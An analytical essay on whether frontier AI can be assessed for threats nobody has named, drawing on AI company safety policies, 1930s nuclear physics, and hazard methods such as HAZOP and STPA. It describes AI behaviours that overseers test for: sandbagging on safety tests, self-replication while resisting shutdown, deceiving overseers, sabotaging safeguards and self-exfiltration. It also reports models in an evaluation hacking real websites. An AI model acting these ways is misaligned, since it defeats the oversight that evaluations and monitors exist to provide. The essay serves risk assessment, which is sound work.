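# Whether threats no one has specified can be meaningfully assessed for frontier AI

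## What a threat model does, and what it means for a threat to be unspecified

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can write software, answer research questions in biology and carry out long tasks alone. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, and many have published policies on how they do it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that also tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Most of them start from a short list of feared harms. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also identifies these three as the common ones.

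A powerful model might also enable a threat that no one has listed, such as a class of weapon that no one has invented yet. It is hard to say whether anyone can assess a model for such a threat, partly because "unspecified" and "assess" can each mean several things.

### How an ordinary assessment runs

An assessment starts from a threat model, which is a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI model contributes. For example, Google DeepMind, whose policy is included in METR's comparison, analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then works out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them.

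The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, illustrates the steps with a biological example. The developer picks a domain, biological weapons, and asks outside experts how an attack might realistically happen. Suppose the experts settle on a small group with basic scientific training as the attacker, and judge that such a group fails today mainly because it lacks hands-on laboratory skill. That missing skill is the bottleneck, so the developer should measure whether the model helps people overcome it. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares their success rates.

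This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. The result is usually compared with a capability threshold, a level the developer chose in advance. Once a model reaches that level, stronger safeguards apply. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safeguards for this kind of threat include filters on what the model will help with, access controls for trusted users, and security measures against theft of the model.

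Test results can't measure the danger from a model until experts have specified the main obstacle to an attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports two results that illustrate this. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. An assessor who thinks the main obstacle is knowing what to write in the protocol will find the first result alarming, while one who thinks it is the laboratory work will be reassured by the second, at least about models of that age.

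The Forum describes two other designs. One simulates a long stretch of an attack from end to end, and the other compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. The comparison depends least on any particular scenario, because it can use broad tests of mathematics, science and problem-solving. But it can clear only models that are no stronger than one already cleared, or about as strong as one whose safeguards they will share. The worry about unheard-of weapons is mostly about models stronger than any before them.

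Other industries often state tolerable risk directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for such a figure. The threat model therefore has to supply the whole link between a test score and a harm. Without one, a high score in chemistry shows only that the AI is good at chemistry. CSIS defines a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

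Suppose a developer tests a model against every listed threat, finds nothing, and concludes that the total risk is low. The developer has assumed that unlisted threats add little to that risk, which is the completeness claim. The tests cannot support this assumption because they cover only listed threats.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, lists "unknown threat models" among the limitations of its own proposal. "It is difficult to anticipate all the different plausible pathways to extreme risk," the researchers wrote, and they expected the difficulty to be worst for highly capable models, which might find creative strategies of their own. They recommended covering as many plausible threat models as possible, monitoring models after release, and designing new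 tests around whatever turns up. That should work tolerably well for dangers that give some early sign. Their table of dangerous capabilities also includes the ability to make scientific discoveries that unlock novel weapons, without specifying what those weapons would be.

### How unspecified is unspecified?

An unspecified threat is a possible severe harm for which nobody has written a threat model. Cases differ considerably in how much is missing.

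The mildest kind of unspecified threat is a new route to harm in a domain already on the list. Companies now set thresholds for this. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons when it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The assessor knows the field, the sort of actor and the rough scale of the damage (comparable to COVID-19 or worse), and can test for the expertise any such project would need without a description of the weapon. In the policy METR quotes, OpenAI likewise defines its "Critical" thresholds by a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", but attaches them to domains it has already chosen.

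More is missing when a threat's whole domain is unlisted, though a domain missing from one developer's list may be familiar to the field. In METR's comparison, for example, Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation and Meta does not. MIT's AI Risk Repository, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites as a prominent catalogue, holds more than 1,700 risks from the literature, and no developer tests for anything close to that number. Many "unlisted" threats are ones that an assessor has passed over, sometimes for practical reasons, and domains that nobody has listed are rarer. Anthropic mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where fully automated research could threaten international security, but for now it confines its evaluations to AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. It names weapons development without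 giving the detailed pathway that a test would need.

There are also kinds of harm that nobody has conceived of. Any example has to come from the past, because giving a current one would mean that someone had conceived of it. No one in 1850 could have worried about a break-in to a computer network, or even judged it unlikely, because no one had the idea of a computer network.

One side of that last distinction dates to 1921, when the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Whether some group will try to use an AI model in a biological attack next year is close to this, because everyone understands the event but there is hardly any basis for estimating its probability. With unawareness, the event is not among the possibilities under consideration at all. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025)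 argues that frontier AI has both problems and that unawareness is more fundamental, since people cannot assign a probability to an event they have not identified. Better data can reduce Knight's uncertainty, but it does not obviously help with unawareness unless it happens to bring the missing possibility to somebody's attention.

Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those they have not imagined. In their model, catastrophes move between these groups in one direction only. Once somebody imagines a catastrophe and writes it down, it leaves the unimagined group for good, and it may later happen. So "unspecified" describes somebody's knowledge at a certain date, which effort can change. Carpenter and colleagues also think that Shevlane and colleagues understated the difficulty of anticipating every pathway, which they consider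 impossible.

### Finding, estimating, deciding

The word "assess" is just as slippery. Risk managers divide the work into stages, and Ziosi and colleagues organise their review around them. Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong. Risk analysis means working out how likely and how severe it would be. Risk evaluation means judging whether the risk is acceptable, which leads into the decision to release, restrict or wait. (The vocabulary is a nuisance: an "evaluation" in AI is normally a test of a model, and in this scheme the test belongs to analysis.)

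Assessors can also find hazards without building a threat model. In safety engineering, a hazard is a source or state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not anyone intends it. High voltage is a hazard, and an engineer can mark it on a drawing without describing anyone who might use it to cause harm. Similarly, an assessor might identify some ability of a model as a hazard without explaining who would exploit it or how. Ziosi and colleagues still list this sort of work among their open problems, which include how to identify events with no historical precedent and how to account for unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly.

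Someone can do one of these jobs and fail at another. A company can decide to guard a model against theft without having found out what a thief would do with it. An analyst can add a margin for unlisted risk, the part of total risk that comes from threats not on the list, without being able to describe any of those threats. Whether such a margin means anything is a fair question about estimating.

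Much of the disagreement over unspecified threats comes from people using "assess" to mean different things. Those who insist on a named threat tend to mean measuring it, since a test needs a target and a threshold needs a justification. Those who favour a structured search, or open-ended testing (examining a model without deciding in advance which danger to look for), mean finding threats. The proposal to count unlisted risk in the total concerns estimating how much risk there is overall. Those who say the gap can never be closed usually mean that no search finds everything, which could be true even if some searches find a lot.

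### Physics in 1930

Suppose a government in 1930 had asked an adviser whether physics might yield a new class of weapon. The neutron, an uncharged particle in the atomic nucleus, was unknown until 1932. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei on which the atomic bomb depends, was discovered at the end of 1938.

In a 1904 lecture on radium to the Royal Engineers, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, the chemist Frederick Soddy spoke of someone who could "destroy the earth if he chose". H. G. Wells put an "atomic bomb" into his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Scientific American's notice of the book that year, now headed *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, traced the weapon to Soddy's writing on radium. It explained Wells's premise that radioactive substances give off energy as they decay, so the results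 would be tremendous if they could decay with explosive speed. The adviser could therefore have learned the domain and the kind of harm from fiction, but not the route. On the scale above, this was the mildest degree of unspecified threat if the adviser had listed atomic energy, and a graver one otherwise.

Estimating the threat would have gone badly, though not because physicists knew too little physics. In the lecture *Available Energy*, the leading American physicist Millikan (1928) combined Einstein's relation between mass and energy with new measurements of atomic weights. The energies he and a colleague computed for radioactive decay agreed with observation, so physicists already had a good idea how much energy a decaying heavy atom gave off. But Millikan dismissed the idea that anyone could exploit it. He argued that the common elements have no energy to give up by disintegrating and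 that the radioactive ones are too scarce to matter, so he called the fear of scientists blowing up the globe a "foolish bugaboo".

Millikan was right about the common elements, but the bomb came from scarce ones, by a process that no one had yet seen. A scarce element is enough if its energy is released all at once. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, made a similar mistake in 1933 when he called useful atomic energy "moonshine". *Anniversary*, an American Nuclear Society article on Szilard, gives his reasoning that accelerating protons fast enough to break up nuclei would take more energy than the break-up released. The argument was sound for protons, but both physicists ruled out the routes they knew and assumed there were no others, which is the completeness claim again. An adviser who distrusted them and put the chance at one in a hundred, or one in a million,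 would have had no basis for either figure.

The government could have paid somebody to follow nuclear physics and reopen the question whenever physicists found a new way into the nucleus, and the neutron would have given them cause within two years. It had no reason to control uranium, because nothing yet distinguished uranium from other elements. Szilard did something like this alone. He reasoned in 1933 that if some element emitted two neutrons when it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, but he knew of no such element. His 1934 patent application, which he later had the British authorities keep secret, mostly describes a device that would not have worked, and a sensible reader at the time could have dismissed it as the work of a crank. When news of fission arrived in 1939, he had already spent five years thinking about what a chain reaction would mean.

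## The case that an assessment needs a named threat

On one view, frontier AI can be assessed only once somebody has named a threat, as was true of nuclear physics. Szilard could monitor that field because he knew what to look for. If a government had told its laboratories in 1930 to test physics for new weapons, they would not have known what to measure or which results should worry them. The large AI companies mostly start from named threats, and they have better reasons for doing so than convenience.

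### What a test takes from its threat model

A test needs something to measure, a result that counts as failure, and a response to failure. A threat model supplies all three. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that might cause severe harm, one threat model concerns people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI therefore measures how much a model helps such people, compared with the tools they had in 2021. A model fails if it gives them enough help to make the weapon. OpenAI calls that level High and will not release a model that reaches it without safeguards against misuse and tighter security.

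The threat model also determines how far testers should go to draw out what the AI can do. OpenAI wants to measure everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the AI, so its testers use a version that hardly ever refuses a request on safety grounds. If the company planned to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the testers would also train the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI also bases its safeguards on specific threats. It lists the plausible routes to harm in a given release, picks a safeguard against each, and sets a standard the safeguard must meet.

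Testers with no threat model might find that a new model designs proteins far better than the last one. That finding would be worth following up, but they couldn't say how much skill would be too much or what a filter should block.

### Effort, false alarms and accountability

Testing takes people and time, and nobody has enough of either to test for everything. Anthropic gave this reason for concentrating on a few threats in its first full Risk Report, a February 2026 assessment of how dangerous its own models are. It expected this focus to produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many threats, and it thought those safeguards would often partly work against other threats.

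Even a threat that a company has chosen can be very hard to test. Anthropic tried to assess whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and it focused on AI research because it understands that field best. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest available answer to the key question was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was nil would have ticked the same box. METR agreed that a catastrophe from this model automating research was very unlikely, but it needed outside evidence to reach that conclusion, including its own tests and months of public use without trouble. If a company has this much difficulty assessing a threat in a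 field it knows well, it would learn very little by dividing the same staff among hundreds of threats.

False alarms are another worry. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things that might help somebody do harm, and testers with no account of how that harm would come about have no basis for ignoring any of them. When Anthropic monitors its own staff's work with Claude, a supervising model checks a sample of Claude's coding work for actions that go against what people want. It flags about 10,000 cases a week, and a second model screens out the common kinds of false alarm. Employees also approve many of Claude's commands by hand. Anthropic admits that this check is weak, probably because almost nothing that employees see is malicious and they have stopped being careful. These checks have a fairly definite target, and a search with no target would presumably flag more.

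The argument from false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm, though. If an alarm only prompts a second look, a company can tolerate many false ones. If it delays a release, each false alarm means losing whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, and managers who have seen several will be tempted to overrule the next.

A named threat also lets outsiders show that a company has made a false claim or broken a promise. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 staff thought the model met its threshold, and METR found this inaccurate because one of them had never directly answered the question. A larger lapse came to light with the second Risk Report, in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not covered those chats between May 2025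 and April 2026. Anthropic then revised its earlier rating of that risk for the worse, as the blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If Anthropic had promised only to look out for danger in general, outsiders would have found it hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

Companies can still loosen a named threshold when it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, predicts that a company whose model crossed a threshold in some apparently harmless way would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. But critics can see when a threshold changes, and they have quoted old versions back at companies.

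### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI states the position most explicitly. Since April 2025 it has tracked a capability closely only if the risk from it meets five criteria:

- *Plausible.* Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe.* The harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
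- *Net new.* Nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement pass. OpenAI calls these its Tracked Categories.

An unspecified threat fails the first criterion because anyone who identified the pathway would have specified the threat. The second criterion excludes dangers that people can describe but cannot yet test for. This exclusion is harder to defend, since the lack of a test doesn't make a danger smaller. Zvi makes this objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and suggests that OpenAI should make a rough judgement in such cases and treat a model as High whenever it suspects the model might be.

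OpenAI does something for these cases. It keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail one or more of the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. There are five of them:

| Research Category | What it means | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High in a Tracked Category |
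| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way round it, or assume a cautious upper bound on ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and gathering resources while resisting shutdown | Promote it to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging protective code | Require safeguards that hold up against it |
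| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone towards such a weapon undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

For each of these, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and publish summaries where it can. Its reasons for putting them on this list differ. It moved nuclear weapons here partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. Its response to sandbagging is to have testers assume the worst within reason if they can't find out what the model is able to do. This means acting on a danger that OpenAI admits it cannot measure well, so it is a little more flexible in practice than its criteria suggest. But every entry on the second list has a name too, and neither list covers threats that nobody has thought of.

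AI self-improvement comes closest to an exception. OpenAI fears that automated AI research would produce new capabilities and risks faster than the company could identify them. The causal pathway leads from a measurable ability to dangers that nobody has named. I think this is a sensible extension of the position, in which the assessor names a source of unknown threats and tests for that source. One could object that it isn't really a pathway to a severe harm, since OpenAI itself calls the consequences hard to predict. The extension also covers only threats that arise through faster AI research, so it would miss a weapon that somebody invents with an existing model.

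### What happened to "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI once had a standing process to look for dangers it had not listed, which it called unknown unknowns. It set this up in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), where it tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive".

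OpenAI gave the job to its Preparedness team, which also ran the tests. The team was to follow new research, watch for misuse of released models, and argue for any new category that seemed necessary. It reported every month to the company's leaders, its board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. A proposal for a new category would go to the advisory group, then to the leaders, whose decision the board could overrule.

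OpenAI's 2023 process was a way of finding threats, and OpenAI never claimed it could measure an unnamed one. The company defined four risk levels, from low to critical, for each named category but none for unknown unknowns, so a danger needed a name and a scale before it could delay a release. Zvi recalls the process as treating unknown unknowns as a threat category "without having to identify them first", and he gave an earlier OpenAI model a score for them. That goes beyond what OpenAI had committed to. Someone who believes that assessment needs a named threat could have accepted the 2023 process, because it kept the list of named threats up to date.

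The 2025 version has no such process, and OpenAI did not include its removal in the list of twelve changes from the beta. The company still does parts of the work in other ways. It consults outside experts, reviews its categories when it learns something significant, and has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. But no particular team now has a duty to run the search and report on it every month. Zvi describes the new method as revising the framework once an unknown becomes known, which seems fair.

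In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with Californian and European law. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, with a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The four risk categories are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The word "foreseeable" excludes risks that nobody could have foreseen, and the framework does not restore the search for unknown unknowns.

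OpenAI describes two practices that are relevant to unanticipated threats. It sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, but only for thresholds it has already written. It also collects reports of possible safety incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. Those reports could reveal an unlisted danger, but usually after it had begun to do damage.

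### How Anthropic picks its threats

Anthropic is less rigid about which threats it lists. In an appendix to the February 2026 report, it says that it looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and in which AI clearly adds to what other technologies already make possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and gives more weight to prevention when there would be little early warning of a threat.

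These criteria don't require a threat to be measurable, but a weapon that nobody has invented still fares poorly under them. It has no history, and nobody can give specific reasons why AI would make it common without saying what it is. The criterion about early warning should count in its favour, since a new kind of weapon might well arrive without any. But Anthropic can't ask how much warning a threat would give until someone has specified the threat.

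Even a named domain can go untested. In version 3.4 of its scaling policy, from July 2026, Anthropic names weapons development but tests AI research instead. Its reasons are that AI research is easier to assess and probably suits the present strengths of AI systems.

There is a reasonable argument for this choice. If AI research is the first kind of research that models can automate, then a model that cannot do it cannot automate weapons research either, and one test covers both. Anthropic calls AI research its "early proxy" for the rest. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with a comparison of models' progress in several dangerous sciences. Such a comparison could use trials of how much models help researchers, or the impressions of experts who have tried to automate their own work. Until somebody makes it, a reassuring result on AI research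 is weaker evidence about weapons research than Anthropic needs.

The list had not grown by August. The second report again covered misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, treating known and novel weapons separately. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from very low to low. It kept automated research at low, but according to ai.rud.is it did so with noticeably less conviction, because models had outgrown its best tests. Cyberattacks were still not among the core threats, although OpenAI has tracked them since 2023. Zvi found the omission odd but acknowledged the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. Two leading companies therefore disagree about how to treat a well-known threat.

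### Persuasion, dropped and half restored

Persuasion is the best test of what these criteria do, because OpenAI had already specified it. In 2023 it defined four levels of persuasive ability. At the lowest, a model is about as persuasive as a poor-quality article. At Medium it matches a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and at High it matches someone able to bring about change across a whole country. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

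In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI explained that it already forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations. It believes many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where online content came from, which it supports. It also says persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion, which concern a specific definition of severe harm.

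That definition counts deaths, grave injuries and financial damage. A model that swung an election might cause none of these directly, so the exclusion follows from the criteria. Zvi suspects that the real obstacle was the demand that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and accepts the underlying idea that a company needn't prevent a harm people can deal with after it starts. But people persuaded by a model might not want to undo the harm. Such a model might also persuade its testers that it was not especially persuasive.

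Both sides seem to me right about different levels of ability. Investigations and content labels are a decent response to a model that writes good propaganda, and OpenAI can reasonably leave much of that to other policies. But investigations and labels don't address a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. OpenAI had written a threshold for such a model, and its reasons for dropping the category mostly concern the less persuasive kind.

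OpenAI brought the category back in 2026 in a weaker form. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and has set no levels for it. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing before release. Over about two and a half years, OpenAI tracked this danger, dropped it, and listed it again without a threshold. When it dropped the category, it didn't cite any finding that models were less persuasive than it had feared. A threat's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that the threat is small, even when the people who wrote the list know about it.

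### From a list to a verdict

Zvi's broader objection is that OpenAI assumes it can list the risks and deal with them one by one, so a model passes if nobody can think of a way for things to go wrong. He allows that this can work for models that only do things people could anticipate. He thinks it fails when a system is cleverer or better informed than its assessors, because such a system can find routes they never considered. The objection is strongest when the AI itself is the adversary. It also applies to some extent to human attackers, since a capable model could suggest a route to them, but they would still need money, materials and time, which assessors know a fair amount about.

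Defenders of the criteria can reply that a list of priorities was never meant to certify that a model is safe. OpenAI says its safety work as a whole addresses a much wider range of risks, and that it set a high bar for the framework so that the worst dangers get proportionate attention. Anthropic says its scaling policy "is not designed to be comprehensive". Similarly, a hospital that screens patients for three diseases hasn't declared them free of all others. I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the tests, because there is nothing wrong with testing for biological weapons first, and no company should stop testing because it can't test for everything.

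The problem arises in deciding whether to release the model, because a release exposes the world to all of its risks, listed or not. The decision therefore depends on the claim that the list is complete as well as on the test results. In February 2026, Anthropic used its listed threats to reach an overall verdict. Under the heading of overall risk, it wrote that the risks were low for each of its priority threat models, with a caveat about faster AI progress, and it judged that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. It counted only the risks on its list but left the range of benefits open, including scientific research, discounts for nonprofits and advice to policymakers.

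A company can defend a completeness claim without having thought of every threat. OpenAI made its best attempt in 2023, when it described its categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The argument is that there may be endless kinds of catastrophe, but only a few abilities are needed to cause one. Someone with an unheard-of weapon might still need a model that was very good at biology, hacking, persuasion or acting alone, and would therefore set off a tripwire. This is a much better argument than a bare list of threats. But OpenAI chose the tripwires for catastrophes it could envision, and a weapon it didn't envision might depend on some other skill, such as materials science, or need less skill in biology than known weapons do. OpenAI has also since removed one of the categories. In the 2025 version, it instead opens by stating its belief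 that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm, and offers no argument for it.

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that any case for safety built on evaluations depends on assumptions that usually go unstated. These include that the threat modelling was comprehensive, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. They want regulators to make developers declare and justify each assumption. They think developers cannot yet justify many of them, and that development should halt where the justification is inadequate.

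Requiring developers to declare the assumption seems hard to object to, because declaring it takes almost no effort and shows readers what a reassuring result depends on. Justifying the assumption is much harder. If the standard is anything like proof that no threat is missing, nobody could meet it, and the rule would in effect ban frontier development. Barnett and Thiergart might accept that consequence, but a regulator who did not would have to say how much justification is enough.

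Anthropic has since stated the assumption for one of its threats. Its August 2026 report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. These include the model copying itself out of the company's control, planting hidden flaws in code to help later models, and undermining decisions in a major government. Anthropic separately argues that the risk of harm through any other pathway is low, under the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Stating this claim openly is a clear improvement, because critics can now challenge it directly.

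Zvi draws on an idea from machine learning. Developers judge a trained model on a held-out test set, examples it never saw in training, because good results on familiar examples are little evidence of how it will do on unfamiliar ones. Anthropic knew its eight pathways in advance and designed its defences with them in mind, so success against those eight is little evidence that the defences would work against a ninth.

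Real incidents come closer to a held-out test. Zvi cites a failure at OpenAI that ended in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. By his account, most of the damage was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, whereas Anthropic's threat model is about harm that a model does on purpose. In one of Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

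## The case for searching for hazards without a list of threats

Assessors can search for unlisted threats systematically instead of relying on imagination alone. Engineers who design chemical plants and aircraft take a description of the system and ask, piece by piece, what could go wrong. The list they produce looks much like a threat model, so an assessment of this kind can end with named threats without starting from any.

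Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend this tradition to AI developers. They are University of York researchers from safety assurance, the field that checks systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. They write that work in that field always begins by settling what the system is and where people will use it, and then identifying hazards. They think the AI researcher's "threat model" is roughly what an international safety standard calls a hazardous event, meaning an event that can cause harm. So they can agree that a test needs a named threat and still expect the assessor to look for the threats first.

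### HAZOP, one pipe at a time

The best-known search of this kind is HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. It began with work at the British chemical company ICI in 1963, according to lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand. The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) from the Department of Planning in New South Wales, Australia, explain how to run one at the state's hazardous plants.

A team of about five to eight people meets around a detailed drawing of the plant's pipes, valves and instruments. The team includes the plant's designers and the manager who will run it, and an independent chair keeps them to the procedure. The chair picks one pipe, and the designer explains what should happen in it. The team then combines a guide word with some property of the pipe. For example, MORE and "flow" give "more flow than there should be". The team asks what could cause this, what would follow, whether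 the operators would notice, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the team records a problem, makes someone responsible for it and moves on without trying to solve it. When the team has gone through all the guide words, somebody colours in the pipe on the drawing and the chair picks the next one. The work is tedious, so the guidelines recommend half-day sessions.

The guidelines use the example of an imaginary refinery that recovers kerosene from waste solvent. One pipe feeds the dirty kerosene into a distillation column, which boils it to separate out the clean part. The table applies the seven standard guide words to that pipe. The first three rows follow the guidelines' example, and the other four extend it.

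| Guide word | What happens in the feed pipe | A possible cause, and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No kerosene arrives | A valve jams. The column gets hotter and its liquid level drops, but the heating controls can cope. |
| MORE | Too much arrives | The flow controller fails. The column fills and cools until liquid floods a connecting line and the column stops working. |
| LESS | Too little arrives | A valve jams partly shut, with much the same result as no flow. |
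| AS WELL AS | Water arrives with the kerosene | Rain leaks into the storage tank. The water turns suddenly to steam in the hot column. |
| PART OF | Only the lighter part of the mixture arrives | Sludge settles in the storage tank, and later comes through all at once. |
| REVERSE | Vapour flows back towards the tank | Pressure builds up in the column. Hot vapour reaches a tank that nobody designed for it. |
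| OTHER THAN | A different liquid arrives | A supplier delivers the wrong solvent, which boils at a much lower temperature and raises the pressure. |

The imaginary team recommends an independent alarm for too much flow. It finds a worse hazard when it applies the guide word REVERSE to the condenser, where the kerosene vapour turns back into liquid. As the column cools after a shutdown, it can suck air in through a vent, and the air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour when the plant restarts. The team proposes filling the space with nitrogen. It also proposes an extra tank to give the hot heating oil room to expand, then notices that the tank's vent would let in moisture, which could cause a steam explosion.

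The team could find this hazard using the drawing, the guide word and someone who knew what kerosene vapour does in air, without starting from a list that included "explosion from air drawn in through the vent". The example shows how HAZOP is supposed to work, but because the refinery is invented, it isn't evidence of how well HAZOP works in practice.

According to the guidelines, the guide words ensure that the team explores "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the design intention. Even if that were true, the team could miss harm that a plant does while every part of it works as its designers intended.

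### STPA, working back from a loss

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is meant to find hazards that arise when no part fails, as well as those caused by failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. The software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which engineers expected but nobody had included in the software's requirements. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. A search for failing parts would have found nothing wrong, because no part had failed.

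STPA has four stages.

1. *Define the purpose.* The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission. They decide where the system ends, and then list its hazards, which here means states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Two aircraft flying too close together is an example. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, all stated broadly.
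2. *Model the control structure.* They draw who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. In an aircraft, the pilots instruct a brake computer, the computer commands the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels.
3. *Find the unsafe commands.* They take each command in the drawing and ask when it could lead to one of the hazards.
4. *Find the causes.* They work backwards from each unsafe command to reasons why someone or something might give it. They also look for reasons why the system might fail to carry out a safe command.

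A command can be unsafe in four ways, all of which are possible for the brake computer. It might not brake after landing, or it might brake during take-off. It might brake too late after touchdown, or it might stop braking while the aircraft is still moving fast. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete". As logic, this is hard to dispute, because a command is either given or not, and if it is given, the problem is in the command itself, its timing or its duration.

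But analysts still have to supply the circumstances that make each command unsafe, and nothing proves that they have thought of all of them. For example, it is dangerous for the computer to brake during take-off but essential after landing. The fourth stage is even more open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a newer procedure for it, and one of its goals is to give analysts a way to review their scenarios for gaps.

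### An AI agent in a materials laboratory

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes a training exercise that applies STPA to a chemical reactor. The loss is that people die from exposure to a toxic chemical, and the hazard is that the reactor releases it. A laboratory run by an AI agent can be analysed in much the same way.

Suppose the agent's job is to discover new materials. It chooses a recipe, robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace, and instruments measure the result, which helps the agent choose the next recipe. A cleaning unit filters the gas from the furnace before it leaves the building, and the agent turns this unit on and off. A human manager sets the agent's goals and can stop the whole laboratory.

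The loss is that people outside the laboratory come to harm. One hazard that could lead to it is that furnace gas leaves the building without cleaning. Whether anyone then gets hurt depends on the wind and on who is nearby. The company controls neither, so the analysts concentrate on the gas. In their drawing, the manager instructs the agent, the agent commands the furnace and the cleaning unit, and gas sensors report to the agent. The command to run the cleaning unit can be unsafe in the usual four ways:

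- The agent doesn't run the unit while the furnace is giving off gas.
- It runs the unit on a gas that destroys the filter, so that later gas escapes.
- It starts the unit after gas has already begun to escape.
- It stops the unit while the hot sample is still giving off gas.

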